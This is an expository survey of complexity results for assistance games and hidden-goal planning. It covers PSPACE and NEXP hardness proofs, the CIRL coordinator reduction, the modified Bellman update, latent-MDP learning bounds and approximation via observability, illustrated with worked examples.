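The formal problem is to decide whether some policy achieves a given expected reward within a fixed number of steps. The number of steps is at most proportional to the length of the problem's description. The assistant's policy may depend on the whole history, because any past action may be evidence about the goal.

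### Why the problem is PSPACE-complete

Fern and colleagues prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete even when the transitions are deterministic. Their proof turns quantified Boolean formulas into assistance problems, because deciding whether such a formula is true is the standard PSPACE-complete problem. A quantified Boolean formula begins "for all x₁ there exists x₂ such that for all x₃ …" and ends with a list of clauses that should all hold. One can read it as a game in which one player sets the "for all" variables and the other sets the "there exists" variables, in the order given. The formula is true if the second player has a strategy that always satisfies every clause.

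The translation works as follows:

1. Each clause becomes a possible goal, and the person's goal is equally likely to be any of them.
2. The person sets each "for all" variable by tossing a coin, and the assistant sets each "there exists" variable.
3. The state records which variable comes next and whether the person's own clause is satisfied yet.
4. When every variable has a value, the assistant earns 1 if her clause is satisfied and 0 if it is not.

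If the formula is true, the assistant can follow the winning strategy, which satisfies every clause and so earns a reward of 1 whatever the person's goal is. If the formula is false, every policy leaves at least one clause unsatisfied for some sequence of coin tosses. That clause may be the person's goal, so the expected reward is below 1. An algorithm that could quickly tell whether an expected reward of 1 is achievable could therefore also quickly decide any quantified formula. Polynomial memory is enough to solve the problem, because an algorithm can explore the tree of possible histories one branch at a time.

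The assistant can see whether the person's clause is satisfied, but this does not help it plan. Once the clause is satisfied, nothing the assistant does matters. Until then, the assistant knows only that her goal is one of the unsatisfied clauses, which it would be trying to satisfy anyway.

Two small formulas show how this works. Both begin "for all x₁ there exists x₂", so the person tosses one coin and the assistant makes one choice.

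| Clauses | Person's x₁ | Assistant's best x₂ | Chance that her clause is satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or not x₂) | true | false | 1 |
| (x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or not x₂) | false | true | 1 |
| (x₁ or x₂) and (x₁ or not x₂) | true | either | 1 |
| (x₁ or x₂) and (x₁ or not x₂) | false | either | 1/2 |

The first formula is true because the assistant can set x₂ to the opposite of x₁, which earns 1 every time. If it had to choose x₂ before seeing the coin toss, it could expect only 3/4. The second formula is false because when x₁ is false, each value of x₂ satisfies one clause and breaks the other, so the assistant earns 1/2. It can earn 1 when x₁ is true, and the two coin results are equally likely, so its best expected reward is 3/4.

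With 50 coin tosses and 50 choices, the person can make 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) different sequences of moves, and the assistant may need a different reply to each. The problem itself is still small, with 202 states and, for a formula of 100 clauses, 100 goals.

Planning is hard here even though the person's coin tosses carry no information about her goal. The averaging rule from the easy case works when the goal affects only the reward. In this construction the goal also affects how the state changes, because the same choice satisfies one person's clause and not another's. To average over the goals, the assistant would need a state that recorded whether each of the 100 clauses was satisfied, and there are 2¹⁰⁰ such combinations. Fern and colleagues note that in many applications the transitions do not depend on the goal, but planning can still be hard in that case. If the person pressed a button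 when her clause was satisfied, the button would have the same effect for everyone, and the problem would be just as hard.

The proof has two limitations. First, it concerns exactly optimal plans and does not settle how hard it is to find a nearly optimal one, because the best expected reward can be almost the same for a true formula and a false one. With 50 coin tosses and 100 clauses, a false formula's best expected reward can fall short of 1 by as little as 10⁻¹⁷. Second, Fern and colleagues call the instances "quite pathological" compared with realistic ones, because the person's actions reveal practically nothing about her goal until it is too late to use the information. In a realistic case, such as looking for a folder, a person's first few clicks usually reveal a good deal about her goal.

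### Suggestions that the person can ignore

Fern and colleagues therefore looked for restrictions on the person that would make planning easier. In their helper-action MDP, the assistant suggests an action before each one the person takes. If she considers it good for her goal, she takes it and the assistant receives a reward of 1. Otherwise she ignores it without penalty and does what she would have done anyway. Fern and Tadepalli (2010) point out in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* that autocomplete works roughly like this.

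Planning remains PSPACE-complete even though the person in this model is competent, accepts useful help and cannot be harmed by a bad suggestion. The proof uses the same formulas, but the coin tosses now come from the environment. The person accepts any value the assistant suggests for a "there exists" variable, except the last, which she accepts only if her clause is satisfied. The assistant can be sure of earning every bonus only if the formula is true.

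This proof works because the person is willing to take either value, so the assistant's suggestion determines what happens later. Suppose instead that her goal makes only one action acceptable in each state. She will take that action whatever the assistant suggests, so a suggestion cannot affect what happens later or what the assistant learns. The assistant then does best by always suggesting the action she is most likely to accept. To find it, the assistant only has to add up the probabilities of the goals that fit each action.

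A more cautious assistant might want to limit its worst-case regret, meaning the largest number of suggestions the person might reject. This problem is in P if each goal has only one acceptable action at each step and the environment involves no chance. The number of rejections the assistant must risk depends on how the paths to the goals branch. Suppose the person has to pass three two-way forks to reach any of eight rooms. She may reject a suggestion at each fork, so even the best assistant can be wrong three times. If the eight rooms instead open off one long corridor, the assistant can always suggest walking on, which she rejects at most once, when she turns into her room.

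Minimising worst-case regret in such an environment is NP-complete when several actions can be acceptable, but never more than some fixed number. This is easier than the general problem because a good plan needs few corrections, so a complete plan is short enough to write down and check. An assistant that weights all goals equally and suggests the action that fits the most remaining goals rules out at least half of them each time the human rejects a suggestion. With a thousand goals, it can be wrong at most nine times.

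| Problem | What the assistant optimises | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Goal known | Expected reward | P |
| Hidden goal, no chance in the transitions | Expected reward | PSPACE-complete |
| Helper actions, random environment | Expected reward | PSPACE-complete |
| Helper actions, no chance in the environment, a fixed limit on acceptable actions | Worst-case regret | NP-complete |
| Helper actions, no chance in the environment, one acceptable action | Worst-case regret | P |

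Fern and Tadepalli attribute the hardness of the general problem to the lack of constraints on the person, who may act randomly or even against the assistant. Their results only partly support this, since the problem in the third row of the table is still hard even though it assumes a cooperative person. But an assistant may not need an exact optimum. For the third-row problem, a simple one-step rule has expected regret no greater than the entropy of the prior over goals.

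### Planning without a time limit

Over short horizons, planning with only the goal hidden is as hard in the worst case as planning in a general POMDP, even though the goal never changes. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that the general problem is PSPACE-complete over such horizons. Littman showed in 1996 that planning is only NP-complete in POMDPs with deterministic transitions. A hidden-goal MDP with deterministic transitions is harder than that because the person can still behave randomly.

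Madani and colleagues proved in 1999 that no algorithm can decide, for every POMDP with no time limit, whether some policy achieves a given reward. According to *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011), this holds for both average and discounted reward. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) gives an intuitive explanation. Even a finite set of states has infinitely many probability distributions over it, so a planner may have to search infinitely many plans before it knows whether a solution exists.

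Discounting makes this less serious in practice. If γ is 0.9 and no reward exceeds 1, all rewards after step 110 are worth less than 0.0001 in total, so a planner can ignore them and come very close to the optimum. Undecidability then affects only the exact comparison with the target. When the aim is to succeed eventually, however long it takes, no such cut-off exists, and even approximating the best probability of success is undecidable in general POMDPs. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013) traces the undecidability results to probabilistic automata, simple machines whose hidden state keeps changing at random.

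Most models of value learning keep θ fixed, which makes approximation possible. *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (Bordais and Raskin, 2026) studies a planner that can see the state but not which of several environments it is in. The environment is drawn once, from a known prior. A hidden goal fits this model if each possible goal is treated as an environment, with its own probabilities for the person's replies and its own rule for which actions lead to success. The paper gives an algorithm that approximates the best achievable probability of success to any precision, so the undecidability of the approximate problem does not carry over to a fixed θ. This result does not settle whether an algorithm could always make the exact comparison.

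Their card game shows why it helps for the unknown to stay fixed. A deck has three cards of two types, and the player must guess which type appears twice. She starts with a 3/4 probability that it is type 2. Drawing a type 2 card raises the probability to 6/7, and drawing a type 1 card lowers it to 3/5. The second result leaves her less certain, but on average a draw reduces her uncertainty from 0.81 bits to 0.75. Because she puts each card back and the deck never changes, her uncertainty cannot repeatedly build back up. In a general POMDP the hidden state can change, so a planner may repeatedly identify it and then lose track of it.

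Bordais and Raskin prove that after enough informative observations, at least one environment will very likely have a probability close to zero. Their algorithm then drops that environment, which changes the achievable probability of success by at most that environment's probability. It repeats this until a single environment remains, which is an ordinary MDP. Before each drop, it must consider every possible result of every informative action. This takes polynomial memory if the probabilities in the input are written in unary, where 1/1,000 needs about a thousand symbols, and exponential memory otherwise. The running time can be exponential even with unary input.

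This guarantee depends on θ staying fixed. If a person's tastes change at random while the assistant is learning them, the hidden part of the state is no longer constant, and the assistant may again have to solve a general POMDP.

An assistant that does not trust its prior could instead look for a policy that does well in every environment. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2025), in *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective*, illustrate this problem with a standard pack of 52 cards. If one card has been removed, a player who keeps drawing and replacing cards will eventually see the other 51 and know which is missing. If a duplicate has been added instead, she can become as confident as she likes about which card it is, but never certain. Chatterjee and colleagues show that deciding whether the chance of success can be brought arbitrarily close to 1 is PSPACE-complete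 in general, but takes polynomial time when the number of environments is fixed. Bordais and Raskin show that the best worst-case guarantee equals the best result under the least favourable prior. An assistant that distrusts its prior can therefore use much the same algorithm, running it for many priors.

### When there are only a few possible goals

The number of possible goals matters a great deal in practice. Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021), in *RL for Latent MDPs*, consider M MDPs with the same states and actions, one of which is picked at random at the start of each episode. Every hidden-goal MDP has this form, with one MDP for each possible goal. Finding an exactly optimal policy is PSPACE-hard, and Zhou, Wang and Du (2023), in *Horizon-Free and Variance-Dependent Reinforcement Learning for Latent Markov Decision Processes*, note that even storing one can take exponential space.

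A planner can compute a good approximation when M is small. A belief over M goals has M − 1 dimensions, so the planner can cover the space of beliefs with a grid and compute a plan for each grid point. With H steps and a grid spacing of δ, Kwon and colleagues put the error at δH² and the running time at δ^(−O(M)) × HSA, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. For ten steps with a reward of at most 1 each, a spacing of 0.01 keeps the loss to at most 1 out of a possible 10. That grid has 5,151 points for three goals, about 4 trillion for ten, and about 5 × 10²¹ for twenty. An assistant choosing among three drinks could easily use this method, but twenty yes-or-no features give about a million possible goals, which is far too many for a grid.

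Bordais and Raskin prove that even with two environments, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the best probability of success unless P equals NP. The grid method is still fast enough for two goals and modest precision. This is compatible with their result because they count the required precision as part of the input. Twenty more binary digits make the input only slightly longer but the grid about a million times finer.

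A crude fallback also works for any number of goals, provided rewards are never negative. The assistant can solve each goal's MDP separately, multiply each optimal reward by the goal's prior probability, and follow the policy for the goal with the largest product. With M goals, that policy earns at least 1/M of the best possible expected reward, because the products sum to at least that reward and the largest is at least 1/M of the sum. The guarantee weakens as the number of goals grows, from a third of the optimum with three goals to a millionth with a million.

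### When the possible goals are unknown

So far the assistant has had a list of possible goals, with how common each one is and what each one implies. Without that list, it would have to learn what kinds of people there are from many encounters. *Reward-Mixing MDPs with a Few Latent Contexts are Learnable* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2022) studies a simple version of this problem. The transitions are the same in every episode, but the reward function is picked at random each time from M possibilities. The learner sees the reward for each action it takes, but does not know the M reward functions or which one currently applies.

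In the worst case, finding a policy within ε of the optimum provably takes at least (SA)^Ω(√M) / ε² episodes when ε is very small. The hard case works like a combination lock. Each of d steps has one right action, and d grows in proportion to √M. A wrong action gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. The rewards for right actions also look like independent coin tosses, even when the learner takes d − 1 of them in one episode. A pattern appears only when the learner takes all d right actions in the same episode, and then the rewards are all 1 slightly more often than chance would predict. With ten actions and six steps there are a million combinations, and getting five actions right gives no hint about the sixth.

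This is a limit on data, so a faster computer would not help. The PSPACE results, by contrast, concern how long it takes to compute a plan, assuming the planner already knows everything except the current goal.

Kwon and colleagues also give an algorithm that always succeeds with enough data. The number of episodes it needs grows roughly as (SA)^(2M−1) / ε², with a smaller exponent if episodes are very short. In the 36-square grid world with five actions, SA is 180. Ignoring ε and some other factors, the algorithm needs about 6 million episodes for two reward functions and about 2 × 10²⁰ for five. The learner must then find reward functions that match its data, and trying every candidate may take time exponential in SA. Kwon and colleagues leave open whether a faster method exists, so the problem may also be hard in computing time.

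An assistant would seldom face exactly this problem. It usually sees what people do rather than a numerical reward, and people's actions can be much more informative than coin tosses. The lower bound also depends on the learner seeing rewards only for the actions it tries. If it saw the reward every action would have given at each step, an amount of data polynomial in M would be enough.

Asking people about their goal afterwards also helps. In the earlier paper on latent MDPs, Kwon and colleagues show that if the learner finds out at the end of each episode which MDP it was in, its total regret after N actions grows only as HS√(MAN), up to constants and logarithmic factors. The average regret per action therefore shrinks towards zero, and the data needed is polynomial in the number of goals. Zhou and colleagues later removed nearly all of the bound's dependence on episode length. An assistant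 could collect this kind of evidence by asking "What were you trying to do?" after each task, provided people answered accurately. Both algorithms still rely on a separate planner to decide how to act while the goal is hidden, and their regret is relative to the best that this planner can achieve.

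## Planning when the human also adapts to the machine

In a hidden-goal MDP, the person's policy is fixed, and the assistant only has to interpret it. But people who know a machine is learning from them may act differently. For example, a woman alone makes coffee as quickly as she can, but if a robot is watching, she may also show it where she keeps the spare coffee. The assistance games of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues include this incentive to teach.

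The paperclip example, in which the human makes two items before the robot makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each, shows when teaching the robot helps the human. Suppose a paperclip is worth θ = 0.49 to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ = 0.51. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that sees two staples will make 90 more, worth 45.9 to her, while a robot that sees one of each will make 50 of each, worth 50. By making one of each, she gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1. In the best pair of policies, she does this whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92. At either end of that range, both choices are worth 51 in total. Because the range is narrow, teaching raises the average total only slightly, from about 69.0 to 69.3 under a uniform prior.

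Teaching makes the problem circular. The assistant needs a likelihood, P(a | s, θ), to interpret what the person does. If the person is teaching, that likelihood depends on how she expects the assistant to respond, and the assistant's best response depends on the likelihood. A designer therefore has to find the person's policy and the assistant's policy together.

### Why two planners are harder than one

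The decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, is the general model of teammates who see different things. The agents share one reward, but each receives its own observations and must choose its actions from its own history. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) proves that planning for two or more such agents over a limited number of steps is NEXP-complete. This rules out a polynomial-time algorithm, and any exact algorithm will most likely take doubly exponential time in the worst case.

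The proof uses a tiling puzzle. The environment picks two squares of a large floor at random and tells each agent the position of one of them. Each agent then names a type of tile for its square. The agents lose a point if their two answers could not both appear in a correct tiling of the floor, for example because the squares are neighbours and the tiles clash. On a floor of 1,024 × 1,024 squares, the game takes only about 40 steps, since the environment reveals the positions one binary digit at a time. But to be sure of never losing a point, each agent needs an answer for each of the million or so squares, and all the answers must fit together. Such a policy exists only if the whole floor has a correct tiling. A single planner who saw both squares would only need to pick two tiles that fit.

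*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the jump from PSPACE to NEXP to the absence of a common belief state. One planner can summarise everything it has seen in a single belief, but two agents with private observations must each also consider what the other may have seen. A channel that made every observation public would turn the problem back into planning for one agent. Weaker kinds of communication may not make the problem easier. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) identifies restricted classes of the problem with complexities from NEXP down to P, and finds that adding communication does not change the worst-case complexity of any of them.

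### One coordinator in place of two planners

An assistance game is a Dec-POMDP with very little private information. Both players see the state and each other's actions. Only the human knows θ, which she learns at the start and which never changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to reduce the game to an ordinary POMDP with one imaginary planner, the coordinator, who sees everything that both players see but does not know θ. Each step works like this:

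1. The coordinator picks an action for the robot and a decision rule for the human. The rule lists one human action for every possible θ, such as "add bread if you want a sandwich, and tomatoes if you want soup".
2. The human looks up her own θ in the rule and takes the action listed there.
3. The coordinator sees her action and eliminates every θ for which the rule listed a different one.

For any pair of policies in the game, some policy for the coordinator earns the same reward, so solving the POMDP gives the best pair. The hidden state consists of the world state and θ. In a general Dec-POMDP, it would also have to include everything each agent has privately observed, and the number of possible observation histories grows exponentially with the length of play. The reduction also shows that an optimal robot needs to track only the current state and its belief about θ, even when the human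 is teaching it.

The difficulty is now the number of options the coordinator has at each step. With 5 human actions and 10 values of θ, there are 5¹⁰ decision rules, about 9.8 million. If the robot also has 5 actions, the coordinator chooses among about 49 million combinations. With 20 values of θ, there are about 10¹⁴ rules before counting the robot's actions.

The reduction also assumes that someone can program both players, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "clearly infeasible in reality". It computes what the pair could achieve if they had agreed on everything beforehand. Without that agreement, two policies can fail together even if each would be optimal with a different partner. For example, a woman might do nothing to signal that she wants a sandwich, while the robot interprets doing nothing as a request for soup.

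### Removing the human's decision rules

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that the planner does not need to search through the decision rules at all. POMDP algorithms often plan backwards from the last step. By the time they consider an earlier step, they have already worked out the robot's possible plans for the rest of the game. A plan σ consists of a robot action a_R for now and a follow-up plan v(a_H) for each action a_H the human might take. The planner can then compute the value of σ in each state s, where s includes θ, with this modified Bellman update:

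V_σ(s) = R(s) + γ max Σ T(s, a_H, a_R, s′) V_v(a_H)(s′)

The maximum is over the human's actions a_H, the sum is over next states s′, and T is the probability of reaching s′. V_v(a_H)(s′) is the value of the follow-up plan starting from s′.

The planner replaces the search over decision rules with a maximum over the human's actions for each value of θ. Suppose the robot plans to make soup if the human adds tomatoes and a sandwich if she does nothing. If she wants soup, adding tomatoes leads to a reward of 1 and doing nothing leads to 0. If she wants a sandwich, the rewards are reversed. The planner picks the best action for each preference, and together these actions form the decision rule. With 5 actions and 10 values of θ, it compares 50 numbers in each world state instead of trying 9.8 million rules.

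This works because the human knows θ and sees the whole state, so once the robot's plan is given, each of her actions has a definite expected value. If part of the state were hidden from her, her best action would depend on her belief about it, and taking a separate maximum for each state would wrongly assume that she knew the hidden part.

Malik and colleagues prove that the modified update still finds an optimal policy and reduces the time and memory for each planning step by a factor of |A_H|^|Θ|, the number of decision rules. The reduction compounds over several steps. With two recipes and two ingredients, each player has three actions (add either ingredient or do nothing), so the coordinator has 27 options at each step and the robot alone has 3. Before any pruning, the coordinator has 27⁴, or 531,441, two-step plans and the robot has 81.

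They measured the gain on this cooking game, in which both players earn a reward of 1 if they complete the recipe the human wants. The times below are for exact planning with two ingredients.

| Recipes | Coordinator's options per step | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 81 | 394.5 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | 243 | Out of memory (16 GB) | 0.16 seconds |
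| 5 | 729 | Out of memory | 0.22 seconds |
| 6 | 2,187 | Out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three recipes, the modified update was about 3,500 times faster than the standard one. With three ingredients, the standard method had not finished after two hours, while the modified one took five seconds. Malik and colleagues also adapted POMCP, an approximate method that estimates the value of plans by random simulation. With four recipes and four ingredients, the adapted version earned an average of 0.63 after 30,000 simulations, compared with 0.43 for the original. One of the games they solved had about 10¹⁰ states, but the number of possible recipes was always below ten. The modified update removes the exponential number of rules, but the other difficulties of planning over beliefs remain.

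In the solutions, the human teaches the robot what she wants through her actions. When the choice is between a sandwich and soup, she adds tomatoes if she wants soup, because only soup contains them. If she wants a sandwich, she does nothing on her first turn. Waiting would waste time if she were cooking alone, but any ingredient she added might mislead the robot. The pair prepared the right recipe every time. When the simulated human ignored the robot and the robot interpreted her actions on that assumption, the pair failed up to half the time.

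The modified update can also handle imperfect people if it replaces the maximum with an average weighted by Boltzmann probabilities. The human must still judge her actions by what the robot will do next, so the model allows for errors in choosing actions but not for misunderstanding the robot. In a test with four recipes, the simulated human and robot succeeded over 90% of the time when the human taught, even if she made Boltzmann errors. When she did not teach, they succeeded about 70% of the time if she was otherwise rational and about 40% if she was not. A pilot study suggested that people do teach robots in this way, but Malik and colleagues describe it as very preliminary.

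Both the coordinator and the modified update depend on θ being the only hidden information. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies games in which each side also sees only part of the world, as when an assistant has read files its user has never opened. Such games are equivalent to two-agent Dec-POMDPs, so finding the best pair of policies is again NEXP-hard. Emmons and colleagues prove that the best assistant must sometimes take actions that obscure the human's view, because she can learn something more important from what it chooses to obscure.

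### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a game in which each interaction is much shorter, but the two sides have to learn to work together. In each of T rounds, the human sees the current θ and takes one action. The assistant sees the action but not θ, and replies with one action. Both then receive the same reward, between 0 and 1. The preference θ may change from round to round, but the whole sequence is fixed before play begins. The assistant finds out only the reward it received, while the human, who knows θ, can also work out what other pairs of actions would have earned.

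The benchmark is the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight. The human's policy assigns an action to each of N preferences, and the assistant's policy assigns a reply to each human action. If the human has M_H actions and the assistant has M_A, there are M_H^N × M_A^(M_H) pairs. With 10 preferences and 5 actions on each side, there are about 30 billion pairs.

This number is much smaller if the search covers only the assistant's policies. That is enough because, once the assistant's policy is fixed, the human takes whichever action brings the result she likes best. The assistant has 3,125 policies in the example, but about 10²⁶ when each side has 20 actions, which is still too many to try.

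The assistant's policy works like a menu. Each item pairs a human action with the assistant's reply, and each human action can appear only once. The value of the menu to a person is the value of her favourite item. Adding an item never makes the menu worse, but the more items it already has, the less a new one adds. For example, adding coffee improves a menu that offers only soup more than one that offers soup and tea. Functions with diminishing returns of this kind are called submodular, and good approximation methods exist for maximising them.

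Ananthakrishnan and colleagues first solve an easier problem, in which the menu can contain fractions of items, and then round the answer at random to a real menu. The rounding loses some of the value. Suppose a woman wants tea, and the fractional menu puts a weight of 0.2 on tea as the reply to each of five human actions. The weights add up to 1, so she counts as fully satisfied in the easier problem. If the algorithm drew each reply independently, at least one action would bring tea with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67, and she would use that action. With more actions and correspondingly smaller weights, the probability falls towards 1 − 1/e, about 0.632. Their rounding method guarantees at least this share of the fractional menu's value.

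The human learns by running the optimisation on the preferences she has seen so far and playing her half of the resulting pair. The assistant runs a separate trial-and-error learner for each human action. This works if the human changes her policy rarely and the assistant adapts quickly when she does. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that total regret, measured against 63.2% of the best pair's reward, then grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the average regret per round roughly halves each time the number of rounds increases sixteenfold.

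If the human and the assistant agree on a code beforehand, regret over T rounds grows only as about √T, the best possible rate. Quadrupling the number of rounds therefore roughly halves the average regret per round. When the human's policy changes, she plays a prearranged string of actions and then spells out the assistant's new policy. With five actions on each side and a million rounds, each announcement takes 23 rounds. Both versions run in polynomial time.

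No efficient algorithm can guarantee more than about 63.2% of the optimum unless RP = NP. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems that can be solved by a fast randomised algorithm that may sometimes miss a "yes" but never reports a false one, and most researchers believe it is smaller than NP. The proof uses games in which the human's actions serve only as signals. Suppose she can ring a bell once, twice or three times, and the assistant can bring any of a hundred trays, each of which satisfies some of her possible wishes. With three signals, the assistant can use only three trays, so the best policy uses the three that together satisfy the most wishes. For k signals, choosing the trays is the maximum coverage problem. Feige proved in 1998 that it is NP-hard to tell cases where some k sets cover everything from cases where no k sets cover much more than 63.2%. A learning algorithm that reliably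 did better than 63.2% could be used to tell these cases apart.

Unlike in the hidden-goal results, the difficulty here comes from deciding what a small number of signals should mean. The preferences are all listed, and there is no long future to plan for. If the human's policy were fixed, the assistant could find its best reply in polynomial time with Bayes' rule. The difficulty would also disappear if the human had a free signal for every preference, because she could assign one to each. People who can type have a huge number of possible signals, so this result may matter less for a chatbot than for a robot that has to interpret gestures. But the algorithms' running time grows with the number of human actions, so they could not treat every possible sentence as a separate action.

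A more serious limitation is that each round is a single exchange, so the assistant cannot ask a follow-up question about the current θ or act cautiously now because it will know more later. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave long interactions with a fixed preference to future work. Their guarantee also requires that preferences not depend on what happens in the game. If an adversary could choose each new preference after seeing the earlier rounds, any pair of learners facing ten preferences and nine signals could lose at least 0.4 per round compared with the best pair in hindsight. Real people's wishes do respond to what an assistant did last time, though rarely in the most damaging way. Finally, the guarantee applies only to a human who runs the prescribed optimisation, which no ordinary user will do.

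### How much the two sides must communicate

The results so far mostly concern computing time. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) asks how much agents would have to communicate even if they had unlimited computation. The model has N agents, some human and some artificial, and M objectives, such as honesty or privacy. Each objective assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each of D possible states of the world. The agents start with different priors and different information, exchange messages, and update by Bayes' rule. They finish when, with high probability, their expectations for every objective are within ε of each other.

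Nayebi proves that in the worst case this takes at least on the order of M N² log(1/ε) bits for N agents and M objectives, however rational the agents are. The paper concludes that encoding all human values is "inherently intractable", but the formula supports that conclusion only if the number of objectives is enormous. For two agents, 100 objectives and an ε of 0.01, the bound is about 2,700 bits, ignoring the unknown constant, or roughly 330 characters of plain text. M can be exponentially large in Nayebi's extreme case, which has a separate objective for every state of the world.

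A stronger bound includes the number of states:

M N² (Dν + log(1/ε))

Here ν measures how far apart the agents' priors are. This bound applies when the agents first construct a common prior in a particular way and no single bit of a message changes the relative likelihood of two states by more than a constant factor. With 100 yes-or-no features, D is 2¹⁰⁰, so even a slight difference in priors would make agreement by this route infeasible. Nayebi also gives a procedure that always reaches agreement. The number of messages it needs is a term proportional to D plus a term that depends on the other quantities. According to *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, Nayebi's informal summary of the work, agents with limited computing power can need resources that grow exponentially with D when rare events matter.

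The model is more realistic than an assistance game in one respect, because it does not assume that the human and the machine start from the same prior. But it requires the two to end up in close agreement, which an assistance game does not. An assistant deciding between a sandwich and soup needs one bit from the person it is helping, and it can serve her perfectly while badly misjudging how much she enjoys either. The agreement criterion would count this as a failure, yet it would count it as a success if she adopted the assistant's mistaken view of her tastes, since it requires only that they agree. Nayebi's lower bounds therefore do not carry over directly to assistance games, where the machine has to learn only as much about θ as it needs to act well.

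## How far the hardness results reach

The usual argument that Bayesian value learning cannot work at realistic scale is that an assistant must plan in a POMDP if it is unsure what someone wants and expects to find out more, and that POMDP planning is intractable.

An argument of the same form would wrongly imply that strong chess programs are impossible. Chess on an n × n board is provably outside P, yet programs beat every human player on the ordinary board, because winning there requires good moves, not a perfect strategy for boards of every size. The conclusion about value learning follows only if its planning problems are among the hard ones and good approximate plans are as hard to find as perfect ones.

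The first premise has exceptions, such as an assistant that will receive no more evidence. But it is true in the cases that matter most for safety, where the assistant asks questions or holds back because it may soon know more.

The second premise holds in the worst case and for POMDPs in general. It is less clear how far it holds for approximate plans or for the POMDPs that arise from watching people.

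### Whether approximation helps

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that POMDP planning is PSPACE-hard, but their proof depends on very fine distinctions between plans. It therefore rules out only algorithms whose error is exponentially small, as Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) point out in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*. Later proofs showed that even computing the best achievable reward to within a constant error is PSPACE-hard in general POMDPs. Golowich and colleagues also prove, under a standard assumption about complexity classes, that some POMDPs have no near-optimal policy short enough to write down.

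For a fixed hidden goal, a simplified version of Fern and colleagues' construction gives a weaker result, that approximate planning around the goal is NP-hard. Each clause of a 3-SAT formula is again a possible goal, but now the assistant sets every variable and the person does nothing. The best expected reward is the largest share of the clauses that any one assignment satisfies. A 2007 theorem by Irit Dinur, which Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) use in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, converts any formula into one that is either satisfiable or such that every assignment breaks at least a fixed share of the clauses. An assistant that always came within less than that share of the best reward could tell these two cases apart, and so could solve 3-SAT.

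However, the fixed share is small. An assistant that sets the variables by tossing coins satisfies a clause with three different variables 7/8 of the time, so only the last eighth of the reward is hard to earn in these problems. The problems are also as artificial as the originals, because the person gives the assistant no clue to her goal before the end. Several researchers have asked how much easier planning becomes when the planner receives better evidence.

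### When the planner can list the beliefs

Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026) explain in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* that planning becomes easier when the planner does not have to consider every possible history or a grid over every possible belief.

The planner may be able to reach only a small part of the space of beliefs. Suppose that every belief it can reach lies within a distance δ of some belief on a list, where the distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Such a list is a cover, and the length of the shortest one is the covering number. If the task lasts H steps and each step's reward is between 0 and 1, the expected reward of a plan differs by at most Hδ between two beliefs this close. The planner can therefore find the best action for each belief on the list and, for any other belief, use the action for the nearest one on the list. Hsu, Lee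 and Rong studied this condition in 2007 and gave an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the covering number.

For example, if there are 1,000 possible goals and the person's first action always reveals her goal, the planner can reach only 1,001 beliefs: the prior and certainty about each goal.

The number of beliefs can also stay small when her actions are less revealing. Suppose that her policy is Markov, meaning that her choice depends only on her goal and the current state, and that her goal affects nothing except her choices. The order of her actions then carries no extra information. The posterior depends only on n(s, a), the number of times she has taken action a in state s:

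P(θ | history) ∝ P(θ) ∏ π(a | s, θ)^n(s, a)

If she picks one of five snacks from the same cupboard on 20 occasions, there are about 95 trillion possible sequences but only 10,626 tables of counts. A planner that stores only the table can plan as well as one that stores the full sequence, however many hypotheses it is considering.

This saving depends on her returning to the same states. The 36-square grid world has 180 pairs of square and move, so there are about 10²⁷ possible tables of counts for 20 moves, which is more than the number of histories. In Fern and colleagues' proof, every step has its own states, so a table of counts contains the same information as the history. A real person's policy also isn't exactly Markov, since someone who has eaten crisps four days running may want a change.

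### When each observation is informative

Golowich and colleagues put a condition on the observations instead. Take any two beliefs b and b′ about the hidden state, and let Ob and Ob′ be the distributions over the next observation that they predict. The POMDP is γ-observable if every such pair satisfies

‖Ob − Ob′‖₁ ≥ γ ‖b − b′‖₁

where ‖ ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences. For example, a sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has γ = 1/2. In the kitchen example, if the observation is the woman's action, γ is about 0.32. The hardest beliefs to tell apart include certainty that she wants coffee and an even bet between tea and soup.

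Their proof shows that a planner in such a problem can act near-optimally using only its recent actions and observations. It compares a planner that remembers everything with one that started from a uniform belief t steps ago and knows only what has happened since. If the two planners' beliefs differ, observability ensures that they expect different observations, so the next observation tends to correct the less informed one. On average, the gap between their beliefs shrinks exponentially as t grows. The algorithm therefore computes the best action for every possible window of recent actions and observations.

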